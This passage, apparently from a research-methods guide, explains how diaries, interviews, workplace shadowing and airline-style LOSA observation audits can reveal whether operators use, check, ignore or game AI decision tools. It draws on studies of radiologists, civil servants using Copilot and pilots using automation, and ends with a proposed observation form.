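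About half of the variation in the share of study time spent with AI came from differences between entries by the same student, which a one-off survey would miss. How much a student used AI therefore depended heavily on what the past few days had involved. But Brody and colleagues have no data on whether students checked the AI's answers. Their subjects were also studying rather than making decisions about patients, which limits how far the results apply to operators.

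If operators make entries in an event-based diary only when they use the tool, the diary will miss the cases in which they ignore it. They should instead make an entry for each decision the tool is meant to inform, whether or not they used the tool. An operator who makes dozens of these decisions a day could record every tenth one, or the first after 10 a.m. and the first after 2 p.m.

### Diaries, interviews and observed tasks in one evaluation

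*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), by the UK Department for Business and Trade, combined several methods. From October to December 2024, the department gave 1,000 staff access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. About 70 per cent had volunteered, and the department chose the rest at random.

Its main source was a one-week diary in November. For each task they did with Copilot, staff recorded its type, how long it took, how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot, and how satisfied they were. The 300 usable diaries contained 1,424 uses, most often transcribing or summarising a meeting. Microsoft's dashboard showed the department what percentage of licence holders used Copilot in each program, but not what they used it for. It provided no data on individuals.

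Staff also recorded whether they had used what Copilot produced. If someone spent ten minutes getting a draft and then threw it away, the evaluators counted ten minutes lost, while the dashboard would have shown that person as an active user. The diary could therefore detect one form of silent non-use, in which the operator obtains the output and disregards it. It couldn't detect tasks for which staff considered Copilot and decided against it, because they made entries only when they used it.

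The department interviewed 13 licence holders in different roles and six colleagues without a licence. Many licence holders said that Copilot saved them time, but the colleagues hadn't noticed any improvement in productivity. The evaluation also found that ethical concerns, particularly about the environment, sometimes limited use, and that people were less likely to use Copilot if colleagues or managers were hesitant about it. The interviewers wanted to learn why some licence holders didn't want Copilot, but they interviewed only people who had returned a diary and colleagues whom those people had named, which excluded licence holders who ignored both Copilot and the diary.

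The observed tasks were a check on the diaries, in which staff estimated their own savings. In 11 sessions, six with Copilot users and five with colleagues who didn't have it, people shared their screens and thought aloud while they did short set tasks such as summarising information or making slides. A facilitator recorded the time, and a second analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot. The separate scoring matters because faster work can be worse. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that staff made slides more than seven minutes faster on average, but that the slides needed correcting. But 11 sessions are too few for a reliable average, and a set task with a facilitator watching doesn't show whether people check or discard Copilot's work on an ordinary day.

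### A short form for one decision

A form for an operator who has just made a decision with an AI tool could have seven questions:

1. When did you make the decision, and what time is it now?
2. What did you have to decide? (A few words, without names.)
3. What did you think before you saw the tool's output? (I had no view yet / I had a view, which was … / I never saw the output.)
4. What did the output recommend, and what did you do?
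5. What or whom else did you consult? (Nothing / the file / a colleague / another program / a phone call / other.)
6. Did you change an entry, or choose between possible answers? (No / I fixed an error / nothing fitted / I wanted to see how the result would change / other.)
7. What mattered most to your decision? (One sentence.)

The first question shows how much the entry relies on memory. The third and fourth distinguish an operator who changed her mind after seeing the output from one who already agreed with it, though an operator who fills in the form afterwards may misremember her first view. The fifth identifies informal checks. The sixth lists input gaming alongside more innocent explanations, which makes it easier to admit, but an operator may still be unwilling to put it in writing.

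Tick boxes also prevent some errors. In the Copilot diaries, some people gave their time savings in minutes when the form asked for hours, and others combined several tasks in one entry. These errors occurred even though the department had tested its new questions on four licence holders. A trial on real shifts would show whether operators can finish the form in about a minute and which questions they skip.

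### Missed entries, fatigue and changed attention

A diary study can have a high completion rate even when few of the people invited take part. Brody and colleagues received 381 of a possible 497 entries, or 77 per cent, but only 71 of the 1,332 students they invited had enrolled. People who use AI a lot, or find it interesting, were probably more likely to sign up. The Department for Business and Trade had a response rate of 32 per cent, and 82 per cent of respondents were volunteers. It found no significant difference in satisfaction between volunteers and those it had chosen at random, so it didn't weight the results. But this comparison doesn't cover the people who didn't return a diary.

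Many of them may have been non-users, who have little reason to spend time on a diary about a tool they don't use. In the main diary week, about a third of licence holders didn't use Copilot at all, according to the dashboard. The department had asked everyone to return a diary whether they used Copilot or not, yet only two of the 300 diarists ticked "Did not use M365 Copilot" when asked how satisfied they were. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the satisfaction question covered the whole pilot, nearly a fifth of respondents left it blank, and the dashboard counted people on leave as inactive.

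A survey takes less effort to complete. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) drew on econometric analysis, interviews and 1,716 survey responses from Copilot users, nearly half of the 3,549 staff in the trial. The two departments ran their trials differently, though, so the higher response rate may have other causes. A survey also doesn't capture the detail about particular tasks.

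Missed entries are rarely random. Operators are most likely to skip the form on their busiest shifts, which may also be when they are most likely to skip the tool or the check. Growing tired of the form also affects the entries they do make. If answering "a colleague" opens three more questions and "nothing" doesn't, people soon learn to tick "nothing". When reported checks fall from the first week to the second, operators may have checked less or grown tired of reporting their checks. If a log records the decisions that should have produced an entry, the researcher can at least see how many entries are missing and on which shifts.

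Keeping a diary can also change what people pay attention to. A radiologist who has ticked "nothing" five times running may start comparing scans so that she has something else to tick. Researchers can guard against this by discarding the first few days of entries, or by asking only half of the operators about checks and seeing whether their decisions start to differ from the other half's. The Copilot dashboard shows no obvious jump in use, with 67 per cent of licence holders active in the main diary week against an average of 64 per cent. But it could easily have missed a change in how diarists worked, because most licence holders kept no diary and a single use counted as active.

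### Who is asking

If operators trust the interviewer, they will explain their reasons and describe checks they made by phone or in another program. An outsider who reports only group results is more likely to earn that trust than a manager, and the researcher should say in advance who will see the notes. Diaries are riskier for operators than conversation because they leave a dated, written record of the behaviour.

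Operators are a poor source of counts, even when they are candid. At the software company, 36 of the 65 people on the standard forms scored their use of AI at 4 or 5, compared with 31 of 33 in the one team that had a different form. The scale's labels differed between the forms, so Verì doesn't treat the contrast as a measured difference in behaviour. Using the same labels for everyone would fix that, but the figures would still describe only the people who were available and willing to talk.

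Trust takes time to build when an operator's admission could harm her, and even an operator who trusts the interviewer can't report influence she never noticed. The Midwestern caseworkers' accounts of adjusting assessments came from months of fieldwork at their agency, and a stranger on a half-hour video call shouldn't expect to hear the same.

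## What does a researcher see by shadowing operators?

A researcher who spends months in a workplace can watch people make decisions as well as hear about them afterwards. She hears a phone call as it happens, so she doesn't rely on the operator to remember it or think it worth mentioning. She can also notice things operators seldom mention, such as a growing queue of cases. But she can't observe their thoughts, so she has to ask questions or find people who talk while they work.

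### Gaining access and choosing whom to follow

The researcher needs permission from the organisation and each operator, and usually from an ethics committee. Operators who think she is inspecting them for a manager have a reason to follow the procedure while she is there, so she should agree beforehand that managers won't see notes about individuals.

An ethics committee may also limit what a researcher can look at, because clients' or patients' details appear on the screens. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026) describes a control room in Wales where two people monitor nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and send specialist teams to about 15 incidents. The ethics approval allowed only pen and paper, and the researcher had to sit where the screens were unreadable. The researcher could see the staff's handwritten notes from one position,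 but had to give up that view to sit facing the staff, where it was easier to see where each person was looking.

This restriction mattered less in Wales, where the service had no AI tool yet and the researchers mainly wanted to know how the two people worked together. In a study of a deployed tool, an observer who can't read the screen can't tell whether the risk score is open. So a researcher should negotiate permission to see the screen before she starts, even if she has to promise not to write down any names.

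If a manager picks the participants, they will probably be people who like the tool or follow the rules. The researcher should also ask to follow someone who dislikes the tool, someone new and someone who did the job before the tool arrived. The researcher should observe different shifts too, since people may skip a check at 3 a.m. that they make at noon. Wilson and colleagues covered three day shifts and two night shifts in the more structured part of their study.

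It also helps to watch the same work without the tool. *Invisible to Machines* (Anichini, Natali and Cabitza, 2024) describes fieldwork in French radiology from 2019 and 2020. The researchers spent about 10 hours observing radiologists who had no AI tool, then about 20 hours at another hospital watching three trainee doctors try one. A researcher who has seen how radiologists normally compare scans is less likely to mistake an old habit for an informal check on the software.

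### Taking notes and asking questions

Notes should separate what happened from how the researcher interprets it. "Score appears at 14:06. Looks for about two seconds. Phones a colleague to ask whether the family has moved" is an observation. "Doesn't trust the score" is an interpretation, and it may be wrong, because the caseworker might have phoned whatever the score was. If the researcher writes the interpretation in a separate column, she can revise it later without losing the observation.

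Silent non-use is easy to leave out of notes because nothing happens. Observers can prevent this by recording, for each decision, whether the output appeared, whether the operator looked at it and whether she did anything differently afterwards. Lebovitz (2019), in *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence*, describes recording much the same things in a US hospital. She spent three or four days a week with radiologists, wrote in a notebook as they worked and filled in the details after leaving each day. When they used an AI tool, she noted how they used it, how far they considered its output and how they reacted, including nonverbal reactions.

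The researcher can ask questions when the operator pauses, ideally after the decision. Neutral wording matters even more than in an interview, because a question that sounds critical could affect how the operator handles the next case. Sometimes a naive question is the most useful. For *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices*, Galsgaard and Buch shadowed staff at two Danish hospitals in 2022–23. At one, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram independently, but AI software had replaced the first reader in low-risk cases. A radiologist they call Theta remarked that the screen named the first reader. The researchers asked why this was a problem if it was part of the procedure.

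Theta said the second reader was supposed to start without any hint of what the first had found. But if the screen named the software, Theta knew at once that the case was low-risk. Theta had also begun zooming in on the software's marks to look for errors there instead of reading the whole image with an open mind. The official procedure still described two independent readings, and a record of both readers' conclusions would have appeared to confirm it.

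In some workplaces, people explain their work without being asked. Radiologists at the hospital Lebovitz studied talked through their reasoning for the trainees beside them. In the Welsh control room, the researcher sat in on five shift handovers, where staff briefly told each other what was going on.

### Coding the notes and looking for contrary cases

To code her notes, the researcher gives each passage a short label, compares the passages that share a label, and splits or merges labels that don't fit. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) did this in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, which covers a longer run of fieldwork at the same hospital. They began with broad labels and noticed how often radiologists expressed doubt or confusion about the AI tools' results. They then collected more data on this and used narrower labels, including "pausing to consider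 AI results" and "quickly disregarding AI results". Radiologists had opened the result in both cases, so a count of clicks would not distinguish the two behaviours.

Labels can also be wrong. Wilson and colleagues counted a conversation between the two dispatchers as general talk if neither identified a particular emergency call. But the dispatchers might discuss a call they were both listening to without identifying it, and the observer would then mislabel the conversation. The researcher checked for this and found it was rare, because the dispatchers almost always asked each other whether they were listening to the same call.

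When an explanation starts to look convincing, the researcher should search her notes for cases that contradict it. If she thinks operators ignore a tool because they dislike AI, she should look for enthusiasts who ignore it and sceptics who use it. Lebovitz and colleagues found that senior and junior radiologists used the tools similarly, and that attitudes to AI were similar across the departments. Neither seniority nor attitude could therefore explain why one department used its tool so differently from the other two.

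### Three radiology departments

The fieldwork behind the 2022 paper began in January 2019 and lasted ten months. The researchers spent more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists and documented over 1,000 cases. They also held 33 interviews, 21 of which were informal conversations during work or short breaks. When Lebovitz wrote her 2019 paper, she had seen over 500 decisions, about a third of them made with an AI tool. If that proportion held, about 330 of the cases in the full study involved AI.

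Of the three departments, one diagnosed lung cancer, one diagnosed breast cancer, and one assessed the bone age of children with delayed growth or puberty. Radiologists in all three were supposed to reach their own view before looking at the AI tool's result. None of the tools explained its results, which differed from the radiologist's view in most of the cases observed in each department.

The lung radiologists searched CT scans, which show the chest in hundreds of thin slices, for small growths called nodules. The software circled possible nodules, often in places the radiologists hadn't picked out. When this happened, the radiologists zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked at the patient's earlier scans. One radiologist examined three marks he hadn't expected, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Lebovitz and colleagues call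 this "AI interrogation", meaning work that relates the tool's result to what the expert already knows.

The breast radiologists each read over 100 patients' images a day, at under three minutes a case. Their software marked suspicious areas, but they usually glanced at an unexpected mark and moved on. One described "blowing off" many of the results. They had seen years of false alarms, such as marks on scars or on tissue that had looked the same for years. They also wouldn't call off a biopsy just because the software had found nothing.

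Bone age seemed the easiest of the three tasks. A radiologist compared an X-ray of the child's hand with pictures in a textbook, one for each year of age. The software had already entered its estimate in the report, in years and months. When this differed from their own estimate, the radiologists looked again at the same X-ray and textbook, and rarely changed their minds. They had no other images to consult, and they couldn't see how the software had arrived at an answer as exact as "11 years 8 months".

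Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three factors that may explain why only the lung group regularly used the results: whether the tool reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time pressure they were under, and how much they could investigate using their images. The lung radiologists were overstretched too, but they thought the tool was worth the extra time because they worried about overlooking a nodule, and the tool could point to one. Breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was cancer, and a mark without an explanation didn't resolve that. The explanation is plausible, but comparing three departments can't show which factor mattered most. The breast group, for example, was under extreme time pressure and had also spent years reviewing results it found unhelpful.

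The study also can't show whether the radiologist or the software was right. In one breast case, a radiologist had called a patient back because of a spot that the software hadn't marked. A colleague looked at the new images and judged the spot benign. Following the software might have spared the patient a second visit, but without years of follow-up nobody could be sure that the spot was harmless.

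### How the observers recognised non-use

Counting displayed results would have made the tools look widely used in all three departments, because radiologists reading scans and mammograms clicked to display the result and the bone-age estimate appeared by itself. Observers saw that lung radiologists then went back to the images and often changed their findings, while breast radiologists glanced at the marks and finished the report they already had in mind. This fits the definition of silent non-use, since the breast radiologists disregarded the output and the system recorded only that they had seen it.

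A technical fault provided further evidence about the lung group. When the software failed to load a result, one radiologist messaged the technician, then phoned, and worked on another case while she waited. She scrolled through the scan several more times before reluctantly writing her report without the result. She probably wouldn't have gone to this trouble if she opened the results only because the procedure required it.

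There is less evidence of blind acceptance. Lebovitz and colleagues write that the breast and bone-age groups mostly ignored the results or accepted them blindly, but nearly all their examples are of radiologists ignoring them. The closest example of blind acceptance is in Lebovitz's 2019 paper, where a bone-age radiologist says she sometimes moved her answer towards the software's. But she also says the software's answer made her reconsider first, so it isn't clear that she accepted it blindly.

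To recognise unreflective acceptance, an observer would have to know the radiologist's first view, then see her drop it without looking at anything else. If she doesn't state that view before the software's result appears, the observer can't tell whether she gave in to the software or agreed with it all along. Researchers can ask operators to state a first view aloud, but this could make them more reluctant to change it.

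The fieldwork dates from 2019. The hospital had introduced the bone-age software the year before and bought the other two tools several years earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about current software. The reasons for ignoring the tools depend less directly on accuracy, because a radiologist with under three minutes for a case and no explanation for a mark would have trouble checking even a much better tool.

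### Fieldwork on more recent tools

Galsgaard and Buch's study, which drew on 24 interviews and 20 sessions of shadowing staff for two to three hours each, also describes how an informal check developed. At one hospital, software graded arthritis in knee X-rays within 25 seconds, and the radiographers who took the X-rays passed the result on to patients. On one radiographer's first day with the system, a more experienced colleague disagreed with the software, and a senior radiologist agreed with the colleague. The team in charge decided to keep the error quiet and left the procedure as it was.

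The radiographer, whom the paper calls Alfa, then began to take an extra look at each X-ray and compare it with the software's written explanation. If Alfa strongly disagreed with the result, a senior colleague would look at the X-ray too. None of this was part of Alfa's official duties, and the colleague who managed the project said radiographers did not assess the images. The checks took time, so the hospital would overestimate the time saved if it assumed staff simply passed on the result.

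At the breast-screening hospital, a radiologist with over 30 years' experience often ignored the software because it slowed the work down. This may have been within the rules, since consulting the software was optional in the higher-risk cases, but it would still count as silent non-use if nobody recorded it.

In a more recent study of people using general-purpose AI, *How Software Engineers Engage with AI*, Garousi, Jafarov and colleagues (2025) shadowed 11 engineers at three sites in Türkiye and Azerbaijan in early summer 2025. They watched each engineer for 90 to 120 minutes, roughly 16 to 22 hours altogether. The engineers did their normal work with tools such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code. The researchers noted the prompts, the answers and whether the engineer accepted, refined or discarded each answer, then talked briefly with the engineer afterwards.

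The researchers found that engineers often gave up on AI after several poor answers and did the work by hand, especially when the task was complex. In one example, an engineer asked ChatGPT for scripts to test a website. The first attempt looked plausible, but some of its tests were wrong and others would break if the page changed. The engineer refined the request, generated the scripts twice more and then wrote them manually. The finished scripts wouldn't show that the engineer had tried AI, and the chat history would show the three attempts but not that the engineer then wrote the scripts by hand.

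However, this example comes from a later stage of the project, after the researchers had given engineers a chart for deciding whether to keep an AI answer and advised them to use it. It can't show what the engineer would have done without that guidance. Garousi and colleagues also don't report how many of the 11 gave up on AI, or how often.

### Learning the job, or already having it

An outsider can watch an operator make a decision without recognising it. In the Welsh control room, staff open only some of the calls on a long and constantly changing list, so opening a call to read the details is already a decision, but a newcomer sees only a mouse click. Wilson and colleagues thought from the outset that observation alone would probably not be enough, because outsiders struggle to make sense of such decisions. The researcher therefore spent over 50 hours in and around the control room, and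 about 50 more in meetings and discussions, learning the staff's vocabulary and routines. The researchers didn't test what they would have missed without this preparation, but it allowed them to distinguish three main decisions. A visitor might have noticed only the last one, whether to send a team.

A researcher who already does the job needs less of this preparation and also knows about work that people do in private. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) is an insider's first-person account from a university. The narrator was setting up Microsoft Copilot so that non-technical staff could ask it about a staff development fund. But a single faculty's transactions would come to more than 35,000 rows a year, too many for Copilot to process at once. The narrator privately wrote a script that combined and summarised the records in smaller files that Copilot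 could handle.

This script changed what went into the tool, but it wasn't input gaming, because the narrator wanted Copilot to be able to answer at all, not to give a particular answer. Someone using the finished system would see only a question and an answer, with no reason to suspect that the answer depended on one employee's script or that the summary might have left out something they needed. An observer sitting beside the narrator might have seen the script but would have struggled to follow the office politics around it. The narrator describes a manager publicly questioning their job title and a senior leader demanding central approval at no cost.

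Those colleagues don't give their side, and the narrator acknowledges that the account of their motives is a matter of perception. An insider has a stake in the story, may take for granted things an outsider would ask about, and has to go on working with the people she describes. The paper draws on field notes and old emails as well as memory, which helps with dates and events but not with other people's intentions. It covers a single case and was published as research in progress.

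*Configuration Work* (2025) takes an approach between these two. Many workers hide or play down unapproved use of AI, so the researchers involved workers as "co-inquirers", who followed a research protocol to examine and describe situations in which they used language models at work. This can reveal uses an outside observer would never see, but only from people willing to take part, and they still decide what to share.

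### Limits, and what shadowing can establish

Shadowing takes so long that most studies cover only a few sites. *From Tool to Agent* notes that studies of deployed AI usually examine one field, or one way of involving AI in the work, at a time. Such narrow coverage can mislead. At the US hospital, a researcher who had visited only the lung department would have concluded that the hospital's radiologists investigate the software's results carefully, and one who had visited only the breast department would have concluded the opposite.

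Rare behaviour is easy to miss. Suppose caseworkers change an entry to get a different score in one case in 200. A researcher who watches 100 cases has about a 61 per cent chance of seeing none of these changes, and after 330 cases the chance is still about 19 per cent. These figures assume that caseworkers behave the same way when she is present, which is doubtful for something they would rather hide.

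Other behaviour is invisible even when she is watching. She can see that a dispatcher looked at the screen, but not whether the dispatcher took in the score. A trainee in the French study looked at a chest X-ray showing unusually large lungs, which the software had labelled normal. He also decided it was normal, but only after checking other information about the patient, such as build and age. Because he explained this to the observer, Anichini and colleagues could tell that he and the software had reached the same answer on different evidence. If he had said nothing, the observer might have concluded that he was following the software.

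The researcher also decides which episodes to publish and how much of each to include. In the 2022 hospital paper, "Dr. D" estimates a child's bone age at 8 or 9, sees that the software's estimate is nearly 10, looks again and keeps her answer. The paper uses this episode to illustrate how rarely the bone-age group changed their minds. The 2019 paper tells what is clearly the same story about "Nadia", in almost the same words, but also includes her remark that she sometimes does change her mind after seeing the software's answer. The two versions are compatible, but the shorter one makes her sound firmer. A second researcher who codes the same notes independently, or operators who read a draft, might notice such a difference.

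The usual defence of small samples is that shadowing is meant to discover kinds of behaviour, and other methods can count them. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), an interview study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, takes this position, using its examples to explain practices and "not to estimate prevalence". The defence has limits, but Theta's explanation is enough to show that a second reader can lose independence when the screen names the first reader, and a hospital with a similar display would have good reason to look into it.

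But researchers often go on to make claims about frequency. Lebovitz and colleagues' main finding is that one department regularly used the AI results and two mostly didn't. They support this with episodes and quotations instead of counts for each department. The contrast they describe is large, and ten months of observation make it credible, but a reader can't tell whether "mostly" means 60 per cent of cases or 95. With over 1,000 documented cases, they could have reported how many times radiologists in each department saw a conflicting result, examined it further and changed their findings. Such counts would describe only the cases they watched. Estimating a rate for the whole hospital would also require a planned sample of shifts.

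## How does a line-operations observation audit work, and how could it be applied to AI tools?

An observation audit can produce counts, which open-ended shadowing usually doesn't. In the airlines' Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), the observer sits in the jump seat, a spare seat in the cockpit, and notes the problems the pilots face, the mistakes they make and how they deal with both. Like operators who work with AI tools, pilots have to decide when to use automation, when to check it and when to do without it, although cockpit automation is much older than current AI tools.

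### From a training question to a safety audit

Delta Air Lines had developed a course in crew resource management, which covers how pilots communicate, share tasks and check each other's work. Its managers wanted to know whether pilots applied the course on ordinary flights. In *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (2003), Klinect, Murray and colleagues, who developed the method, explain that Delta had evidence only from simulator training and from line checks, in which an examiner assesses a crew on a scheduled flight. Many managers thought both were good at exposing gaps in proficiency but poor at showing how crews actually worked together.

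In 1994, Delta and researchers from the University of Texas put observers in the cockpit. Pilots learned by letter that the observations were not line checks and that all the data would go straight to the university. Within three months, a team from the airline and the university made more than 450 observations. TWA, US Airways and American Airlines ran similar audits over the next two years.

These early audits rated teamwork. The Texas researchers then began to record the difficulties crews encountered and the errors they made, starting at Continental Airlines. Klinect and colleagues date the Continental audit to 1996, while the US aviation regulator, the FAA, dates it to 1997 and traces the research it funded back to 1991. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, endorsed the method in 1999 and published a manual, *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)*,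 in 2002.

### Threats, errors and responses

LOSA observers sort what they see using a scheme called threat and error management. A threat is a situation outside the crew's control that complicates the flight and adds some risk, such as a thunderstorm or a mistaken instruction from a controller. An error is something the crew does, or fails to do, that departs from its own intentions or the airline's expectations. If ground staff load the wrong amount of fuel and the pilots notice, the observer records a threat, because someone else made the mistake and the pilots had to manage it.

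ICAO lists five types of error: deliberately breaking a rule, forgetting a procedure or carrying it out wrongly, miscommunicating, lacking knowledge or flying skill, and taking an unnecessary risk that no procedure covers. The observer also records whether the crew catches the error, makes it worse or fails to respond. The error may then have no consequence, lead to another error or put the aircraft in an "undesired state", such as the wrong altitude, from which the crew may still recover. Observers record harmless errors too, because the airline wants to learn how crews catch them.

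A wrong output from an AI tool fits the definition of a threat, since the operator didn't cause it but has to deal with it. The error categories are less suitable. A deliberate departure from procedure counts as an error even if it does no harm, so most workarounds would be errors. An informal check has no category and would appear only in the description of how the operator managed the threat. "Fail to respond" covers both a crew that ignored an error and a crew that never noticed it, and a researcher studying silent non-use needs to keep those apart.

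### The ten operating characteristics

Klinect and colleagues define LOSA by ten characteristics and maintain that an audit without all of them isn't a LOSA.

| Characteristic | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Jump-seat observation on regular flights | To see ordinary work, without the pressure of a test or training flight |
| Anonymous, confidential data | To prevent anyone from tracing a record to a pilot |
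| Voluntary participation | To show that this isn't a line check; many refusals are a sign of distrust |
| Joint sponsorship by management and the pilots' association | To give pilots a signed agreement that the airline won't use the data for discipline |
| A form focused on safety | To record the conditions that affected the crew as well as what the crew did |
| Trusted, trained observers | To reduce suspicion and make records consistent |
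| A trusted place to send the data | To keep individual records away from management |
| Data-cleaning meetings | To remove mistakes and make unwelcome results harder to dismiss |
| Targets for improvement drawn from the data | To give the airline something specific to change and measure again |
| Feedback to pilots | To show that the audit led to something, so that pilots accept the next one |

Most of the observers should be regular pilots from the airline. Management and the pilots' association each draw up a list of candidates, and only people on both lists are invited. Two or three retired pilots from outside the airline usually join them. Training lasts five days, with two in the classroom, two for trial observations and one to compare results and settle the logistics.

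The developers base the list on experience and don't report comparing audits with and without a particular characteristic. Some of them work for the LOSA Collaborative, a private organisation that helps airlines run these audits, so they have an interest in how strictly people define the method. But most of the reasons in the table apply equally to a hospital or a benefits office.

### One flight, from the jump seat to a target

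Suppose an observer asks two pilots before departure if she can join their flight, and they agree. If they had refused, she would have approached another crew without asking why. As the aircraft taxis, the controller changes the departure runway. The first officer enters the new route in the flight management system, the computer that stores the route and guides the autopilot along it. The airline's procedure requires the captain to check the entry against the chart, but he is talking to the controller and doesn't check it. The entry happens to be correct, and the flight departs normally.

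The observer writes only a few words in a pocket notebook, to avoid making the pilots uneasy. During the cruise, when they are less busy, she asks them how the airline could improve safety and training. The captain complains that runway changes at that airport always come too late.

Afterwards she may spend three or four hours writing up the flight. The form has space for an account of each phase, ratings of teamwork, details of the approach and landing, and separate worksheets for threats and errors. She enters the late runway change as a threat and the missed check as a procedural error. For the error, she records the response as "fail to respond" and the outcome as "inconsequential". She leaves out the pilots' names, the date and the flight number, and sends the form to the agreed collection site.

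Once all the observations are in, three to five people from different parts of the airline review the recorded threats and errors with an analyst. They look up whether the manual requires the captain's check. They delete any error that an observer recorded because a pilot omitted a callout that no written procedure requires. According to ICAO, preparing the data typically takes longer than collecting it.

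In this case the procedure exists, so the error stays in the database. The airline can learn very little from one missed check. But if crews skipped the check after 30 of 50 late runway changes, and on only 10 of 200 other departures, the airline would have a target for improvement. ICAO advises that the audit report describe such problems and leave the solutions to the airline's own experts. They might change the procedure, or ask the airport to announce runway changes earlier. The airline can repeat the audit two or three years later to see whether crews now make the check.

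After its first audit, Continental developed an error-management course for all its pilots, and it repeated the audit in 2000. Klinect and colleagues quote the airline's manager of human factors training, who reported better use of checklists and 70 per cent fewer approaches that failed to meet the airline's criteria for a stable approach. The improvement is large, but the person who reported it was responsible for human factors training. The comparison also doesn't include an airline that made no such changes, so it can't separate the effect of the course from everything else that changed in the four years between audits.

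### How crews use automation

A group of US regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots' representatives later used LOSA data to study how crews work with automated flight systems. Its *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) drew on combined results from 9,155 flights worldwide and more than 2,200 narratives written by observers. The narratives came from flights on which the observer had rated the crew's use of automation as poor, marginal or outstanding, so they are useful for finding out what good and bad crews do differently, but not for estimating what a typical crew does.

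An autopilot's mode determines what it does, such as following the programmed path or holding a steady rate of climb. How pilots used these modes contributed to more than 40 per cent of the poor or marginal ratings in take-off and climb and in descent, approach and landing. Some crews became confused even though they announced and cross-checked their mode selections as the procedures required. The crews who avoided confusion worked out in advance what the system would do next and discussed it in more depth than the procedures required. This is close to an informal check, and an auditor looking only for compliance would have had no reason to record it.

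Pilots also regularly switched to more basic modes when the programmed functions couldn't easily meet a controller's instructions. Only one flight in ten went as the crew had originally planned and entered it. Pilots thus routinely set part of the automation aside when circumstances changed, which didn't necessarily mean they distrusted the system. A caseworker may similarly disregard a risk score because she has learned something since the software calculated it.

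The narratives also suggested that many crews skipped or shortened the cross-checks of what they had entered. This tended to happen when the runway or departure route changed late, when the cockpit was busy, or when someone had revised the performance figures. The missed or shortened checks rarely caused a problem with the flight path. The working group reasoned that the systems had become so reliable that crews saw little benefit in laborious checks. One airline called this a "lack of suspicion" and was trying to train its pilots to be more suspicious. But the group thought urging crews to be more suspicious wouldn't be enough if they remained under the same time pressure.

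Users of AI tools may face the same incentive. If a tool is wrong in one case in 200, an operator who checks every output will confirm 199 correct ones for each mistake she finds. An audit can show whether she stops checking altogether or concentrates on cases that look doubtful.

### What flight recorders and line checks miss

The captain's missed check would be hard to find with other methods. Airlines analyse flight recorder data to see how often and where aircraft exceed set limits, but the data don't show what the crew did beforehand. This flight exceeded no limits. During a line check, with an examiner grading him, the captain would probably have checked the entry. ICAO warns that behaviour during training and line checks only approximates what crews do when nobody is monitoring them. LOSA works only if pilots don't treat its observers as examiners. The crew would also be unlikely to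 file an incident report, because nothing went wrong and crews no longer notice shortcuts that have become normal practice.

Recorders can collect data on far more flights than observers can join, so they are better for counting rare events. The two methods complement each other. In the LOSA data that the working group used, 87 per cent of unstable approaches ended in a landing within all the limits, 10 per cent ended in a safe landing that exceeded some limit, and in 3 per cent the crew broke off the approach. A recorder can identify an unstable approach, but to learn why the crew continued, the airline needs someone who heard whether they discussed it.

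An AI tool's interaction log is the nearest equivalent of a flight recorder. Having a supervisor sit beside a caseworker to assess her is more like a line check.

### Maintenance and ramp work

According to ICAO's manual, there was no reason why LOSA couldn't work outside the cockpit. The FAA and US airlines later adapted it for aircraft maintenance and for the ramp, where ground staff load and service aircraft. *Implementation Guideline for Maintenance Line Operations Safety Assessment (M-LOSA) and Ramp LOSA* (Ma and Rankin, 2012) lists 11 steps for implementation, beginning with senior management's approval. The version described in an FAA brochure (2014) keeps LOSA's characteristics largely intact but replaces observation from the jump seat with observation of colleagues during normal work.

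In an FAA survey, organisations auditing ramp work reported between 200 and 11,000 observations, while those auditing maintenance reported between 5 and 30. Five observations can reveal a problem but give almost no indication of how common it is.

A trial at the engineering subsidiary of a large British airline shows how the audit has to change for work other than flying. A flight has an obvious beginning and end, but a maintenance engineer moves between the office, the stores and the aircraft, so the researchers chose the line check as their unit of observation. In maintenance, a line check is a set of routine inspections and servicing tasks on one aircraft, not an examination of the crew. The researchers divided each check into preparation, the work itself and completion. After 12 test observations, seven engineers watched colleagues carry out 56 checks at four sites, for an average of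 two and a half hours per check.

The observers recorded an average of 7.8 threats and 2.5 errors per check. The most common problem was that engineers worked without the checklist or worksheet, which happened in half of the observations. They generally used the lists for weekly and more extensive checks, the only checks for which the records department kept them, but not for daily checks or checks between flights. They said the lists were too long, included tasks they couldn't finish in the time available and didn't follow the order in which they worked. The airline set up a group to review the lists.

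An audit of an AI tool could similarly estimate how often people don't use the tool, identify the tasks where this happens, and give a reason that management can act on. Without the engineers' explanations, the airline might have concluded that half of its checks needed stricter supervision.

### A proposed form for AI tools

The form below is an untested proposal. Each observation covers one decision that the tool is meant to inform, from when the operator opens the case until she records her decision. The observer fills in a form whether or not the operator uses the tool.

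| Item | What the observer records |
|---|---|
| Case | A random code for the operator; the type of decision; how many cases are waiting; interruptions, missing information or faults in the tool. No names, dates or case numbers. |
| Output opened? | Appeared by itself / operator opened it / operator didn't open it / failed to appear / couldn't see the screen |
| Output looked at? | Yes / no visible look / couldn't tell |
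| Operator's own judgement | Stated before the output appeared / stated only afterwards / not stated. What was it? |
| Checks | What or whom the operator consulted, before or after the output appeared, and what she compared. "None seen" if there were none. |
| Inputs changed after a result appeared? | No / yes / couldn't tell. If yes: the old and new entries, the old and new results, and any reason the operator gave. |
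| Decision | Followed the output / departed from it / followed it in part / no output. Did the operator record a reason for departing from it? |
| Account | Three or four sentences describing what happened, in order, including anything the operator did well |

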